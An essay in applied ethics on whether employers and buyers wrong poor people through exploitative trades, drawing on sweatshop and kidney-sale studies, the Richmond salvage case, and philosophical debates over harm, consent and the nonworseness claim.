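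Even when someone else's act breaks the chain of causation, the earlier conduct may still have been a cause. In a case Lipton discusses, somebody carelessly leaves a lift shaft open. A boy who knows the lift isn't there pretends to be its operator and invites a visitor to step in. On Hart and Honoré's account, the boy's trick means that the open shaft did not cause the visitor's injury. Lipton finds this hard to believe. We would certainly blame the boy, but leaving the shaft open was also a cause.

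The rule in Kennedy decides who is guilty of manslaughter, not who should pay for the woman's treatment. Lord Bingham said in that case that causation is not "a single, unvarying concept". In civil law, people often have to pay for harm because they bear the risk of it, whether or not they caused it. Owners of buildings and vehicles are sometimes liable on this basis.

### When every alternative is bad

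All of this assumes the woman's decision was free. In *The Concept of Voluntariness*, Olsaretti argues that people are responsible for their choices only if those choices are voluntary. A choice is not voluntary if it is made because there is no acceptable alternative, and Olsaretti judges what is acceptable by an objective standard of well-being. So somebody who chooses champagne because they think no other drink is acceptable still chooses it voluntarily.

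In *The Concept of Voluntariness*, the paper to which Olsaretti was replying, Colburn (2008) describes two of Olsaretti's examples. Daisy wants to leave her city in the middle of a desert, and she is free to go because nobody would stop her, but she stays non-voluntarily because she would die on the way. Wendy is not free to leave her city because it has an impassable fence around it, but she stays voluntarily because she is so happy there that she would stay even without the fence.

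The woman took the job at the press because she had no acceptable alternative, so by this test her choice is non-voluntary. Without the job she would earn barely enough to live on, and she would turn it down if she were not poor. The man's choice is probably non-voluntary too, depending on what would have happened if he hadn't paid his debts.

People's beliefs about their options matter as well as the options themselves. If the woman could have found a safer job nearby but believed there was none, Olsaretti's account would still count her choice as non-voluntary. In another of Colburn's cases, a robber points an empty gun at a bank manager to make her open the safe. She doesn't know the gun is empty, so she acts non-voluntarily. Colburn concludes that people who want others to be able to choose voluntarily should give them good information as well as decent options.

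This account faces strong objections. Bornschein (2022), in *Should Libertarians Reject the Free Market?*, discusses a case from Gordon Barnes in which you are lost in the desert and meet someone who offers to let you follow them out. You have no acceptable alternative, but nobody has wronged you. Olsaretti replies that it would be unjust if the guide first made you sign a contract to work for ten years at subsistence wages, because the guide would then be helping to force you. Bornschein answers that you are forced by being lost, which isn't the guide's fault.

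Bornschein also worries that if a choice made for lack of alternatives can't create an enforceable obligation, nobody could enforce a contract against a very poor person, even if the other side was poor too. Lenders would then have little reason to lend to very poor people, who would find it harder to escape poverty.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to cancel the contracts of the poor, but it doesn't help the employer much. We can hold the employer responsible for the woman's hand and still let her keep her contract and her wages. The guide comparison doesn't help the employer much either, because the employer owns the press that hurt her, while the guide did not put you in the desert.

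The case would be different again if the trader had also created the bad options. In *R v Wallace*, described in an update to a criminal law textbook (Oxford University Press, 2018), a woman injured a man so badly that he asked doctors in Belgium to end his life. The judges reasoned that his request did not come from "free and unfettered volition", because it was a direct response to what she had done to him. Most employers have done nothing like this to the people they hire, but some help to limit their options. *Sweatshops, Choice, and Exploitation* (Zwolinski, 2007) cites a 2000 report by El Salvador's labour ministry on 229 export factories with about 85,000 workers. None of the factories had a union with a collective contract, and they sacked and blacklisted workers who tried to organise. If a worker in one of these factories accepted an unguarded machine because she had no way to bargain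 for a guard, her employer was partly to blame for her lack of bargaining power too.

Zwolinski nevertheless defends sweatshops against the charge that poverty makes workers' consent worthless. A mugger's victim who hands over a wallet has made a choice, even though the mugger gave them only two options. A passer-by who thinks death is better than dishonour would be wrong to stop the victim. Likewise, Zwolinski argues, a worker who chooses a sweatshop from a few bad options has shown that she prefers it to the others, and taking it away would not help her.

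This argument is a reason not to interfere with the worker's choice, but it doesn't justify the employer's conduct. The victim's choice doesn't excuse the mugger, and Zwolinski says that workers' choices may not make their employers' conduct permissible. Viner (2019), in *Rethinking a Defense of Sweatshops*, makes a similar point with the example of a drowning swimmer. Someone who could easily bring the swimmer ashore instead sells them food, water and a float for $100 an hour. The swimmer would choose this over drowning, but it is still a terrible way to treat them.

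### What people agree to when they accept a risk

Still, the woman did decide to take the job, and it would be insulting to treat the decision as somebody else's. T. M. Scanlon, whose view Colburn discusses, separates two kinds of responsibility. A choice can be *attributable* to you, so that people may judge you for it. You are *substantively responsible* for the result only if you can't complain about the burdens it brings. In an example Scanlon takes from Aristotle, a ship's crew throw the cargo overboard to keep the ship from sinking in a storm. The decision is theirs, but they are not to blame for the loss. Colburn finds the distinction obscure and thinks Scanlon applies it inconsistently. But we need something like it to say that the woman chose the job and can still complain about losing her hand.

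What the poor party can complain about depends on what they agreed to. Consent can make an otherwise wrongful act permissible. Removing a man's kidney without his agreement, for example, would be a violent assault. Consent can also cover dangers that remain when everyone has taken proper care. If a man sells his kidney understanding that a few sellers fall ill whatever the surgeon does, and he then falls ill, he has less of a complaint than if nobody had warned him.

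Consent to a risk does not usually cover carelessness. Patients who sign a form before an operation accept that it might go wrong, but they don't accept a drunk surgeon. The woman agreed to work with a dangerous machine, which can injure workers even in a well-run factory, but that doesn't mean she agreed to let the employer ignore her safety.

If the worker could see that the press had no guard and took the job anyway, she accepted that particular danger, and the employer's case is stronger. Zwolinski thinks workers can waive some of their rights by choosing a job, and perhaps this is one of them. But a waiver counts most when the person could have kept the right, and she could keep this one only by turning down the job.

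### Why the press had no guard

Suppose a guard would add 20 cents to the cost of each hour she works. The employer could fit one, keep paying her $3, and still make $6.80 an hour, down from $7.

Her poverty explains why she accepted the press as it was, but not why it was dangerous. If she were just as poor but the press had a guard, she would take the job and almost certainly keep her hand. If she had savings but the press had no guard, she would turn the job down and keep her hand, but the press would be just as dangerous for whoever took the job instead.

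The employer might reply that poverty indirectly explains the missing guard, because nobody has to make a press safe when people are queuing to use it as it is. This is often true, and is probably why dangerous workplaces are more common in poor countries. But poverty can only lead to a missing guard if an employer decides not to fit one. That decision was free, deliberate and informed, and for an employer making $7 an hour from each worker, fitting the guard was an acceptable alternative. If a free and informed decision breaks the causal chain, then the employer's decision breaks the chain that leads back to the woman's poverty.

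The argument is weaker for some employers. A workshop owner who sews shirts for a foreign brand at almost no profit might have to close if they paid to put a guard on every machine. The decision to leave machines unguarded is then partly a response to the price the brand pays, so the brand may bear some of the responsibility.

It is also weaker if the workers would rather have the money. Twenty cents an hour is a rise of almost 7 percent for someone on $3, and a poor person might sensibly choose it over a guard. An employer who explained the odds honestly, offered the choice and paid the extra money would be much less responsible if a worker lost her hand. In our case the employer keeps the saving, and she gets neither the guard nor the 20 cents.

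The kidney sale is harder, because nobody can make it safe the way a guard makes a press safe. The seller will have one kidney for the rest of his life whatever the buyer does. But the buyer and the clinic can check that he is healthy enough to sell, look after him later and pay the price they promised. If he falls ill because they skipped these things, he is in much the same position as the woman. If he falls ill although they did everything properly, it would be unfair to blame them, but they may still owe him treatment, just as many people think an employer should pay for an injury that no inspection could have prevented.

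### Kidney sellers in Chennai

So far we have assumed that the poor person gains at least something from the trade. In February 2001, Goyal, Mehta, Schneiderman and colleagues tested this by interviewing 305 people in Chennai who had sold a kidney, on average six years earlier (*Economic and health consequences of selling a kidney in India*, 2002).

*Sellers and losers*, the researchers' article in Frontline, gives an average price of 50,000 rupees, then a little over $1,000 and about twice what the seller's family earned in a year. According to Hinduism Today (2002), the sellers had expected an average of $1,410, and 96 percent of them sold to pay off debts.

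Goyal and colleagues found that three quarters of the sellers were still in debt at the time of the interviews. Average family income had fallen by a third since the operation, and more of the families were below the poverty line. About 86 percent of the sellers said their health had got worse, and 79 percent would advise others not to sell. Goyal told reporters, "We were expecting that they would break even."

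A serious weakness of the study is that it had no comparison group. People who sell a kidney are usually in deep financial trouble, and even without the sale, some of these families would have grown poorer and some sellers would have become less healthy over six years. So we can't tell how much of the fall in income and health was due to the operation. The finding about debt is less open to this objection, because nearly all the sellers had hoped to pay off their debts and most were still in debt six years later.

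The interviews also make it hard to say that all the sellers agreed. Most were women, and at least some had husbands who forced them to sell. Goyal told VOA, the American broadcaster, that the researchers often had to interview people in front of their families, so other women may not have felt able to admit that they were pressured. A buyer can't claim a woman consented if her husband made the decision. In a trade where this happens regularly, a buyer who doesn't check risks injuring someone who didn't agree to sell.

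### Factory jobs in Ethiopia

The evidence on factory work is better, because researchers have assigned jobs by lottery. *Impacts of industrial and entrepreneurial jobs on youth* (Blattman, Dercon and Franklin, 2020) describes an experiment with 947 people who applied for work at five Ethiopian firms between 2010 and 2013. The firms bottled drinks, grew vegetables or flowers, or made shoes or clothes. The applicants were 22 years old on average, and four fifths were women.

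The firms screened the applicants in their usual way, and then a lottery divided them into three groups. The firms offered jobs to 304 people. Another 285 got about $300 in cash and five days of business training, and the remaining 358, the control group, got neither. The researchers interviewed people again after about one year and about five years.

The jobs paid $1 to $1.50 a day and took 45 to 50 hours a week. Blattman and colleagues describe the workplaces as professional and well maintained, and say the firms never forced anyone to work. But dust, chemical fumes, wet floors and sharp tools were common. Some workers fainted from standing too long or breathing in solvents or pesticides.

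The table shows weekly earnings from all kinds of work, at 2010 prices, when a dollar bought about 13.5 birr. The last two columns give the difference from the control group, and an asterisk marks statistically significant differences.

| | Control group | Job offer | Cash grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly earnings after one year (birr) | 34.2 | +3.0 | +12.0* |
| Weekly earnings after five years (birr) | 35.0 | −4.0 | −1.7 |
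| Weekly hours of factory work after one year | 7.5 | +3.0* | −4.1* |
| Weekly hours of factory work after five years | 6.1 | +0.6 | −3.5* |

After a year, people with a job offer were doing 40 percent more factory work than the control group but earning about the same overall. They were also more likely to report serious health problems, even though the average employee had left within weeks or months. After five years there was no sign of either harm or benefit. Any lasting decline in health was small at most, and only about one in six people were still doing factory work. The cash grant raised earnings by a third in the first year, but this gain had disappeared after five.

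These results don't fit the idea that a sweatshop job is a clear step up. People seem to have used factory jobs as a stopgap until they found something less rigid and less risky. Most applicants had only a hazy idea of what the work would be like, and many learned the wage only when the firm hired them. They could correct a mistake by quitting, as most did, but quitting can't undo a permanent injury such as the loss of a hand.

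The experiment has limits too. People reported their own earnings and health, and they knew which group they were in. Only five of the roughly 300 firms the researchers approached took part, mostly because few firms were about to hire a large batch of workers. Those offered a job ended up with only about three months more factory experience than the control group, so the results are little help in judging the effects of ten years in a factory. And a group of about 300 is too small to measure the risk of rare accidents. The experiment would probably miss an injury that happens to one worker in a thousand each year, such as losing a hand in a press.

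Other factories may do better. Blattman and colleagues mention another experiment in Ethiopia, by Abebe, Buehren and Goldstein (2020), with different firms and applicants, in which factory job offers raised employment and earnings in the short run. An employer who says its workers are better off may therefore be right, but would need to know how much they earned before, how many get hurt and why so many leave.

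## Can a trade that makes someone better off still harm them?

Suppose that the woman's press has a guard, nobody gets hurt, and she earns $3 an hour where she would otherwise have earned $2. Her employer neither caused her poverty nor injured her. The employer may therefore seem not to have harmed her at all, and paying her $3 instead of $5 may seem ungenerous at worst.

But if underpaying the woman harms her, it breaks the stricter duty not to harm, and the employer needs a much better excuse than higher profits. Whether it harms her depends on what harm is, and philosophers disagree about that.

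### Better off than what?

On the simplest account, an event harms you if you would have been better off without it. *A Simple Analysis of Harm* lists this as one of the two most prominent accounts of harm. By this test, the $3 job benefits the woman.

We could also compare her with how she was doing before, as *A Hybrid Account of Harm* (Unruh, 2022) does as part of a broader theory. Or we could compare her with how she would have fared if the employer had acted as they should. If the employer should have paid $5 an hour, she loses $2 an hour, or $4,000 over a 2,000-hour year.

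The comparisons can come apart in other ways if the employer also kept out a rival who would have paid $5:

| What we compare her $3 with | An ordinary $3 job | A $3 job where the employer kept out a rival paying $5 |
|---|---|---|
| What she would earn without the employer | $1 better off | $2 worse off |
| What she earned before | $1 better off | $1 better off |
| Fair terms | $2 worse off | $2 worse off |

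We can say that the employer made the worker better off by less than they should have, or that they made her worse off than she should be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the choice between these descriptions probably doesn't matter much, because the verdict on the employer is the same. That seems right if we only want to know whether the wage is unfair, but it matters which description is true if duties not to harm are stricter than duties to help.

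Comparing the $3 job with fair terms also raises a problem, because the employer could have acted permissibly either by paying $5 or by hiring nobody. The woman is $2 worse off than if she had been paid $5 and $1 better off than if she had not been hired, so we need a reason to use the first comparison. Harb and Leland (2019), in *Exploiting disadvantage as causing harm*, consider whether a duty to help her could supply that reason, since hiring nobody would then be wrong too. But many poor people need help, and the employer could fulfil the duty by helping someone else. The same $3 job would then harm the woman if the employer gave nothing to charity but not if the employer gave generously, which is hard to believe.

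### Oil for a dollar a barrel

A court once had to decide whether to compare a bargain with no deal or with fair terms. In August 1849 the American whaling ship *Richmond* ran onto rocks in thick fog near the Bering Strait. It had been at sea for three years and was nearly full of whale oil. The crew got ashore, but the coast was barren, the sea would start to freeze within about three weeks, and the nearest safe port was 5,000 miles away in what is now Hawaii.

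Three other whaling ships soon appeared. The master of the *Richmond* asked the first to take his crew aboard and said its crew could help themselves to the oil. But one of the other captains would take oil only if there was an auction, so they held one, with no real competition. One captain bid a dollar a barrel and the others bid 75 cents, while the *Richmond* itself went for $5. Nobody paid on the spot.

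The *Richmond*'s owners later sued the owners of two of the ships. The buyers replied, correctly, that the sale was better for everyone than losing the whole cargo. In the US Supreme Court's *Post et al. v. Jones et al* (1857), Justice Grier answered that this argument "proves too much", because it would justify any sale to a rescuer. At the auction, Grier wrote, "one party had absolute power, and the other no choice but submission".

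The court declared the sale void and treated the buyers as *salvors*, people who rescue property at sea and can claim a reward for it. It awarded them half the value of the oil and whalebone at the first safe port, plus payment for carrying the owners' half on to New York. This was generous for a couple of days' work at little risk, although the voyage was unusually long. The buyers said they had given up the chance to fill their ships by catching whales themselves, but the court thought this chance was small and that the reward made up for it.

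So the court compared the sale with a fair reward for rescue, even though the buyers had not caused the wreck and the owners would have got nothing without them. But the court was deciding who owned the oil, and it never said that the buyers had harmed anyone. Some of its reasons also don't apply to factories. For example, a captain's power to sell cargo in an emergency depends on there being a market for it.

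The owners were also better placed than the woman, because they already owned the oil when the rescuers arrived and courts had long experience of setting rewards for rescue. The woman has a claim to $5 only as a matter of fairness, and there is no agreed way to work out the figure.

### Harm without a comparison

Some philosophers think harm should not be defined by comparison at all. In one of Unruh's examples, Al breaks Tim's nose, but someone else would have done it if Al had not. Tim is no worse off than he would have been, yet a broken nose is clearly a harm.

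On the other leading account, harming someone means causing them to be in a bad state, whatever would have happened otherwise. Harman (2009), in *Harming as Causing Harm*, lists pain, discomfort, disease, deformity, disability and death as bad states. So a surgeon who cuts you open to save your life harms you, but is justified because the operation prevents something worse. Harman thinks this explains why we treat surgery as a last resort.

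Shiffrin (2012) argues in *Harm and Its Moral Significance* that preventing harm usually matters more than providing benefits of similar or even greater size, and that the comparative accounts struggle to explain why. Shiffrin also finds Harman's list too narrow, because many harms do not affect health. Shiffrin's earlier work focused on states that impair people's *agency*, roughly their ability to run their own lives.

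Applied to the $3 wage, this can't mean that the employer harmed the woman simply because living on $3 an hour is a bad state and the wage put her in it. Otherwise, anyone who partly relieved another person's suffering would be harming them.

Harman discusses a case adapted from an objection by Matthew Hanser. A film of fatty tissue over a patient's retina leaves the patient almost blind. A surgeon can safely remove only some of it, after which the patient can see shapes and colours but not fine detail. Harman accepts that the surgeon need not have harmed the patient, because the surgeon has only reduced a problem that was already there. If a laser instead cured the retina completely but damaged the nerves behind it, leaving the patient with the same partial sight, the surgeon would have harmed the patient, though justifiably, because the remaining impairment would be a new one.

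Raising the woman's income from $2 to $3 is like removing part of the film. The employer has made her less poor, and the poverty that remains was there before. An illness she got from the job would be more like the nerve damage. On Harman's account, the Ethiopian factories harmed the workers who fainted from breathing in solvents, and would have harmed them even if the jobs had made them much better off overall. A low wage on its own is harder to count as a harm.

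### A broken arm and a low wage

Harb and Leland argue that unfair terms put people in new bad states. One is having to make a demeaning choice, where a poor person must either go without things she needs or volunteer for a position that treats her as an inferior. Another is lasting dependence, which they say is common in ongoing exploitation but not universal. If a worker's pay is too low for her to save or look for something better, she has to keep going back to an employer who could easily replace her.

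It can be right to harm someone to save them from something worse. In Harb and Leland's example, Truvi can save Lucian from drowning only by breaking his arm as she pulls him out of the river, and she is morally permitted to do so. An employer could say that a low wage is like the broken arm, a small harm that saves the worker from a larger one.

Harb and Leland reply that Truvi had to break the arm, whereas the employer doesn't have to pay so little. They imagine that Layla will hire Adam only if she makes a very large return, which requires a wage that only a desperate person would accept. No one else will hire or help him. In a sense, Adam needs the low wage to escape destitution, but only because Layla won't accept a smaller profit. It is as if Truvi could have pulled Lucian out by his collar but refused to save him unless she could break his arm.

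This argument holds even if Layla owes Adam no help. Harb and Leland say she would still wrong him if she had already given all she should to a malaria charity. So the argument also applies to the woman's employer, who had no duty to hire her but could pay her $5 and still keep $5. Harb and Leland leave open the case of employers who could make no profit at fair wages.

Adam agreed to the job, but Harb and Leland say he did not agree to have only two options, and would have preferred a set that included a fair wage. Ferguson (2024) gives consent much more weight in *Exploitation's grounding problem*, arguing that a worker who validly consents gives up her claim to fair terms. People who buy cigarettes or lottery tickets can likewise waive their claims, even though these purchases tend to leave them worse off. If rights exist to protect our interests, it would also be odd to say she can't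 waive her right to a fair wage when an unfair job serves her interests better than no job. But Ferguson's conclusion holds only when the consent is valid, and fraud or coercion could make it invalid.

The idea that the employer harms the woman by giving her a demeaning choice has another problem. Before the employer came, she had only the $2 work, and the employer added an option without taking any away. If her choice is now demeaning, that seems to be because the employer ought to have offered something better. But this explanation relies on the comparison with fair terms that the non-comparative account was meant to avoid.

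A job can harm a worker if it creates lasting dependence that did not exist before. She might sell her land to move to a factory town, or borrow from her employer and have to stay until she repays the loan. Whether this happens varies from job to job. In the Ethiopian experiment, most people left the factories within weeks or months, so these jobs do not seem to have trapped many of them.

### Barry's reply

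In *Harm, responsibility, and enforceability*, Barry replies to Harb and Leland, granting that exploitation may be a harm in the non-comparative sense but denying that this settles how strict the duty not to exploit is. Harms that leave people worse off than they would have been and harms that don't may not be equally serious. Barry reserves the strictest duties for people who give rise to cost, which an exploiter usually doesn't.

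Harb and Leland think exploiters have stricter responsibilities than people who wrongly fail to help. Barry points out that failing to help a poor person also leaves her facing demeaning choices and dependence, and worse off overall than exploiting her would. We also shouldn't compare an exploited person who is stuck in her situation with a neglected person who isn't, since the cases would differ in more than the exploitation. People in need would normally rather meet an exploiter than someone who does nothing. Barry accepts that some forms of exploitation may be so degrading that leaving the person alone would be better. But failing to help can be degrading too, as when someone watches with amusement while another person drowns.

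Philosophers also disagree about whether the benefits of an exploitative trade reduce what the exploiter owes. Harb and Leland imagine two rich countries that have both failed in their duty to help a poor one. One then trades with it on unfair terms, which saves thousands of lives, and the other refuses to trade. Barry and Øverland suggested that the benefits of such a trade might reduce what the first country owes. Harb and Leland think it would be perverse to condemn a trade for harming people and then count its benefits as help. In their view, the poor country now needs less, but the rich country must still give as much as before, to other people if necessary.

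Suppose the employer ought to give $5,000 a year to help poor people, and the woman gains $2,000 a year from her job. If the employer could count her full gain toward this duty, they would owe only $3,000 more. On Harb and Leland's view, the employer would still owe $5,000, although less of it might have to go to her. Harb and Leland seem to be right even if the job doesn't harm her, because a duty to help normally requires us to give something up, and the employer has made $14,000 in profit from her work.

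### What depends on the word "harm"

Part of this dispute is about how to use the word "harm." *Some Acts Really Harm* (Eggleston 2025) rejects Alastair Norcross's view that no act really harms anyone and that acts are only better than some alternatives and worse than others. If Norcross is right, then once we know that the $3 job is better for the woman than no job and worse than a $5 one, there is no further fact about whether it harms her.

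Unruh also distinguishes being in a harmed state from being harmed by someone. If a doctor gives a dying patient a drug that slows the illness, the patient is still in a harmed state, but the doctor has not harmed them. The woman may be in a harmed state because she is still poor, but that doesn't mean her employer harmed her.

Some of the disagreement is substantive. Suppose an employer promises the woman $5 an hour but pays her only $3. She is still $1 an hour better off than if she had never met the employer. But the employer has stolen $2 an hour from her, and almost everyone would say that this harms her. So her overall gain can't show that the employer did her no harm.

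The promise gave the worker a claim to the $5. How we should judge the employer who offered $3 from the start depends on whether she had a claim to $5 before anyone promised it. If she did, underpaying her is more like theft than a lack of generosity, and Harb and Leland are right to treat it as a serious wrong. If she did not, Barry's comparison with someone who fails to help is closer to the truth. The non-comparative account of harm doesn't determine which is right.

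The strictness of the duty also matters less for some employers than for others. The woman's employer could pay the fair wage and still make $5 an hour, so even a fairly weak duty would require it. A workshop owner who would have to close if they paid $5 has a much better excuse, and for them it matters a great deal whether underpaying a worker is more like breaking her arm or failing to help her.

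## Can profiting from someone's need be worse than doing nothing?

Whether underpaying the woman is more like harming her or failing to help her, her employer can argue that it cannot have acted worse than a firm that considered her town and stayed away. Nobody criticises that firm, though it did nothing for her, while her employer raised her income from $2 an hour to $3.

Alan Wertheimer turned this reply into an argument. Applied to the woman's job, it goes like this:

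1. The employer may refuse to hire her.
2. She agrees to the $3 job, which leaves both of them better off than no job would and harms nobody else.
3. A trade like that cannot be morally worse than refusing to trade.
4. An option that is no worse than a permissible one is not wrong.
5. So the employer does nothing wrong by hiring her for $3.

Step 3 is the nonworseness claim. Faraci's *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim* points out that Wertheimer did not accept it. In Wertheimer's view, a trade that produces a gain raises the question of how to divide it fairly, which doesn't come up if the two sides never deal with each other. In one of Wertheimer's examples, a man is free not to marry the woman he is seeing. He proposes, but only on unfair terms for money, childcare and housework, and she would rather accept than not marry him. Wertheimer thought it reasonable to say that marrying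 her on those terms is worse than not marrying her.

Zwolinski uses the claim to put the burden of proof on critics of sweatshops. He argues that if they think a sweatshop that helps its workers a little does wrong, while people who do nothing for those workers don't, they must be relying on an *interaction principle*, on which helping someone through a trade gives you duties to them that you could have avoided by staying away. In 2007 he argued that the obvious versions of this principle fail, and left it to critics to find a better one. In 2008 he added that such principles are unfair to the trader, who is already doing more than morality requires. In 2012 he and Benjamin Powell accepted that hiring people may create new duties, but said that workers can waive them to get the job.

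Kates (2022), in *Sweatshops, Exploitation, and the Nonworseness Claim*, illustrates a difficulty for critics of sweatshops. In the example, Apple makes its products in Chinese sweatshops, while an invented rival, Mapple, makes its own in automated Californian factories. People condemn Apple and praise Mapple, although only Apple has done anything for poor workers in China.

### Perhaps refusing is wrong too

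One can resist the argument by denying that the employer may refuse to hire anyone. The philosopher Joe Horton does this with a case that Muñoz describes in *Exploitation and Effective Altruism*. Bob will lose his sight unless he gets $1,000 for a medical procedure. You offer him the money if he works in your sweatshop for 100 days, 16 hours a day, without breaks. It seems wrong to exploit Bob and permissible to keep your $1,000, but he would much rather be exploited.

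Horton concludes that keeping the money is wrong as well. Bob's labour is worth far more to you than $1,000, so you could give up your profit to make his work easier and still break even. Horton thinks that if you can spare someone a serious harm without making yourself or anyone else worse off, you must. The woman's employer could pay her anything up to $10 an hour without losing money. If Horton is right, and her poverty is a serious enough harm, turning her away would also be wrong, so her employer could not use the option of hiring nobody as a defence.

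Muñoz objects that the trader may have no way to break even. Many foreign domestic workers in Hong Kong work 15 hours a day, six days a week, and must leave if they lose a job and can't find another within two weeks. The arrangement looks exploitative, but the government has to weigh economic growth against the migrants' welfare, and may have no idea which terms would let it break even. Horton could say that profiting from people is not wrong when breaking even is impossible. Muñoz thinks this needs defending, because you would still be using Bob's desperation to enrich yourself.

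Also, an employer can hire only so many people. Even if it is wrong to leave everyone in the town at $2 an hour, it doesn't follow that the employer owes a job to this woman rather than her neighbour.

### Berkey's two versions

Berkey (2021), in *Sweatshops, Structural Injustice, and the Wrong of Exploitation*, addresses this difficulty by distinguishing two versions of the nonworseness claim. Both apply when a trader, A, is permitted to refuse to deal with B. WE (for "wrongful exploitation") holds that a voluntary and mutually beneficial trade with B can't be wrongful exploitation. W (for "wronging") holds that such a trade can't wrong B *and only B*.

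Berkey imagines ten people who will die without a certain drug. Another person, A, has one dose and offers it to whoever will hand over 90 percent of their income for life. All ten beg for it. A gives it to B, and the other nine die.

A was free to refuse B, since A could have given the dose to one of the others at a reasonable price. But A plainly exploits B, so Berkey rejects WE. He keeps W, because the nine who got nothing also have a complaint, and B's is hardly stronger than theirs. A owed all ten, not B in particular, a duty to save one of them for a reasonable price.

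Berkey then applies this to a clothing company choosing where to build a factory. Everyone it hires will be glad to have the job, but in China and Bangladesh local pay and conditions are those of a sweatshop.

| Town | Workers' well-being now | Their well-being if hired on local terms |
|---|---|---|
| X, in the United States | 50 | 55 |
| Y, in China | 15 | 22 |
| Z, in Bangladesh | 13 | 16 |

Most critics of sweatshops think that if the company builds in Z on local terms, it wrongs the workers there and nobody else. Berkey finds this implausible, because the people hired in Z end up better off than the people in Y, for whom the company does nothing. He also imagines that people in all three towns write to beg for the factory, and the chief executive picks Z because of what its people say the factory would do for them. It would be odd if only the people in Z had a complaint.

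For Berkey, the group that matters is everyone in the world poor enough to accept sweatshop work. If the company may refuse to help any of them, he argues, then hiring some of them on terms they welcome can't be wrongful exploitation. In an essay for the magazine Noema, he sets out three claims that can't all be true:

- Sweatshops wrongfully exploit their workers.
- Companies have no duty to hire any of the world's poor.
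- If you may do one thing, then doing something else that is better for a person, and that she agrees to, can't be wrong because of how it treats her.

Zwolinski gives up the claim that sweatshops wrongfully exploit people, and most critics give up the nonworseness claim. Berkey instead gives up the claim that companies have no duty to hire the poor. He compares building the factory in the American town with using the only dose of the drug to ease someone's back pain.

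Berkey's main argument against other critics concerns the advice they would have to give. Suppose a chief executive asks whether to hire poor workers abroad or much richer ones at home. A critic who thinks that duties of fairness begin with hiring would have to say that the company may hire at home, and must do so unless it will pay workers abroad well above the usual local wage. On this view, a company that already ran a sweatshop could stop doing wrong by sacking everyone there and hiring Americans. Berkey doubts that anyone who cares about poor workers could give this advice.

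Berkey's alternative is demanding. It implies that companies that boast of making their products at home are often doing something wrong, even if they make them in a struggling American town. It also fits multinational companies better than small local employers, because it bases the duty on a company's wealth and on the benefits it gets from an unjust world economy. A small local employer has little of either, and may have no duty to hire or help anyone. Berkey would then have to say that such an employer does not wrongfully exploit the woman by paying her $3, even if paying her $5 would leave plenty of profit.

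### When the wrong option is better than a permitted one

Some philosophers think an act can be wrong even though it is no worse than something we are free to do. Muñoz explains this with another of Horton's cases. A building is about to collapse on two children. You can save one or both by holding open a way out, and either way the weight will crush your arms. You are allowed to save nobody and keep your arms. But if you are going to sacrifice your arms, it is wrong to save only one child, even though that is surely no worse than saving none.

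According to Muñoz, this is puzzling only if we rank all our options on one scale and assume that everything above a certain point is permitted. Muñoz thinks what is permitted depends on how strong the moral reasons for an option are and on whether we have a *prerogative*, a permission to avoid sacrifices. Losing your arms justifies saving nobody, but it can't justify saving one child instead of two, because you lose them whether you save one or both.

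The $3 job isn't quite like the rescue, because saving the second child requires no extra sacrifice, while paying $5 costs the employer another $2 an hour. If the employer's interest in keeping their money justifies hiring nobody, why doesn't it also justify paying $2 less? Paying $5 would only reduce the employer's profit, since they would still be $5 an hour better off than with no worker. But we still need a reason why the woman should get that $2.

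Faraci's reason is fairness. The complaint about the $3 wage is that the employer keeps too much of what the employer and the worker produce together, and they have nothing to divide until the employer hires her. He agrees, though, that some interaction principles are bizarre, such as one that lets you give nothing to charity but requires you to give 10 percent of your income if you give anything. Under that principle, unlike in the wage case, people would owe more because they had been generous.

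He combines three principles:

- Making people better off is good but optional.
- It is wrong to divide a gain unfairly, unless a fair division is impossible or would be wrong for some other reason.
- It is wrong to force people to do what they are free not to do.

On these principles the employer may hire nobody or may pay the woman fairly, but may not pay her $3.

Faraci also argues that the nonworseness claim is obvious only to someone who already thinks that nothing matters except well-being and consent. He compares it to a cruder claim, that a trade can't be wrong if it leaves both sides better off, even if one of them was forced into it. People who care about consent would reject that cruder claim at once. Faraci does not think his argument proves the nonworseness claim false, only that nobody can defend it without first taking sides on what matters morally.

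Benjamin Ferguson finds views like Faraci's paradoxical because they forbid an act that produces more of what their holders value. Faraci replies that this assumes morality is only about producing good outcomes. Most people think a surgeon may not kill one patient to save five, even though more people would live. Faraci also reports Adam Bailey's argument that people who judge acts by their outcomes should reject the nonworseness claim too, because they think we must bring about the best outcome we can. Faraci answers that few of them still hold that strict view.

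Faraci therefore builds a theory for people who judge acts by outcomes but allow that some good acts are optional. Fairness takes priority when someone can improve well-being without any loss of fairness, and well-being takes priority when the two conflict. The employer could achieve both by paying $5, so the $3 job ranks below no job. If the employer could not pay $5, the same $3 job would rank above no job. Faraci admits that he designed the weighting to give this result.

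All of these views share a drawback. An employer who turns the woman away satisfies Faraci's principles, and one who pays her $3 breaks them, although she would much prefer the $3 job. The philosopher Richard Arneson calls a morality "perverse" if it tells people to act in a way that leaves everyone worse off than they could have been. Faraci's principles don't require the employer to turn her away, since they allow paying her $5, but they forbid an employer who won't pay more than $3 from hiring her.

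### A share of what she made

Faraci relies on our feeling that the wage is unfair, and Kates tries to explain that feeling. Suppose A has an oven and ingredients, bakes a cake alone and offers B a few slices. B may hope for more but has no right to it. Now suppose A can't bake and gets B to bake the cake in A's kitchen with A's ingredients. A was free to ask another neighbour instead, but the cake now belongs to both A and B, and A can't simply decide how much of it B gets.

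Kates argues that defenders of sweatshops treat wages as a gift from the firm when they say that firms "provide help" or "confer benefits" on workers. But the firm and its workers make the product together, and neither could make it without the other. Each therefore has a claim to a share in proportion to what they contributed, even if the worker earned less before taking the job.

Kates also answers an objection based on other people's needs. Someone still living on $2 an hour would gain more from an extra $2 than a woman who already earns $3, so why should the employer give the money to the woman? Kates replies that the poorer person may have other claims, as a citizen or a human being, but did not help make this product.

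This explains why fairness might matter only once the two sides work together, but not what wage would be fair. Kates takes no position on whether owners and workers contribute equally, so we can't tell from the cake example whether the woman should get $4, $5 or $7 an hour.

Another problem is that she agreed to $3. Kates answers that the agreement mostly reflects bargaining power, since the employer can wait for another worker but she can't wait for another job. Powell and Zwolinski would say that she has waived her claim to more. Kates replies that the claim isn't hers alone to waive, because a worker who accepts less makes it harder for others to hold out for a fair wage. This may be true in many towns, though Kates accepts that it may not be where jobs are plentiful. But the reply relies on harm to other workers, and the argument we are testing assumes there isn't any.

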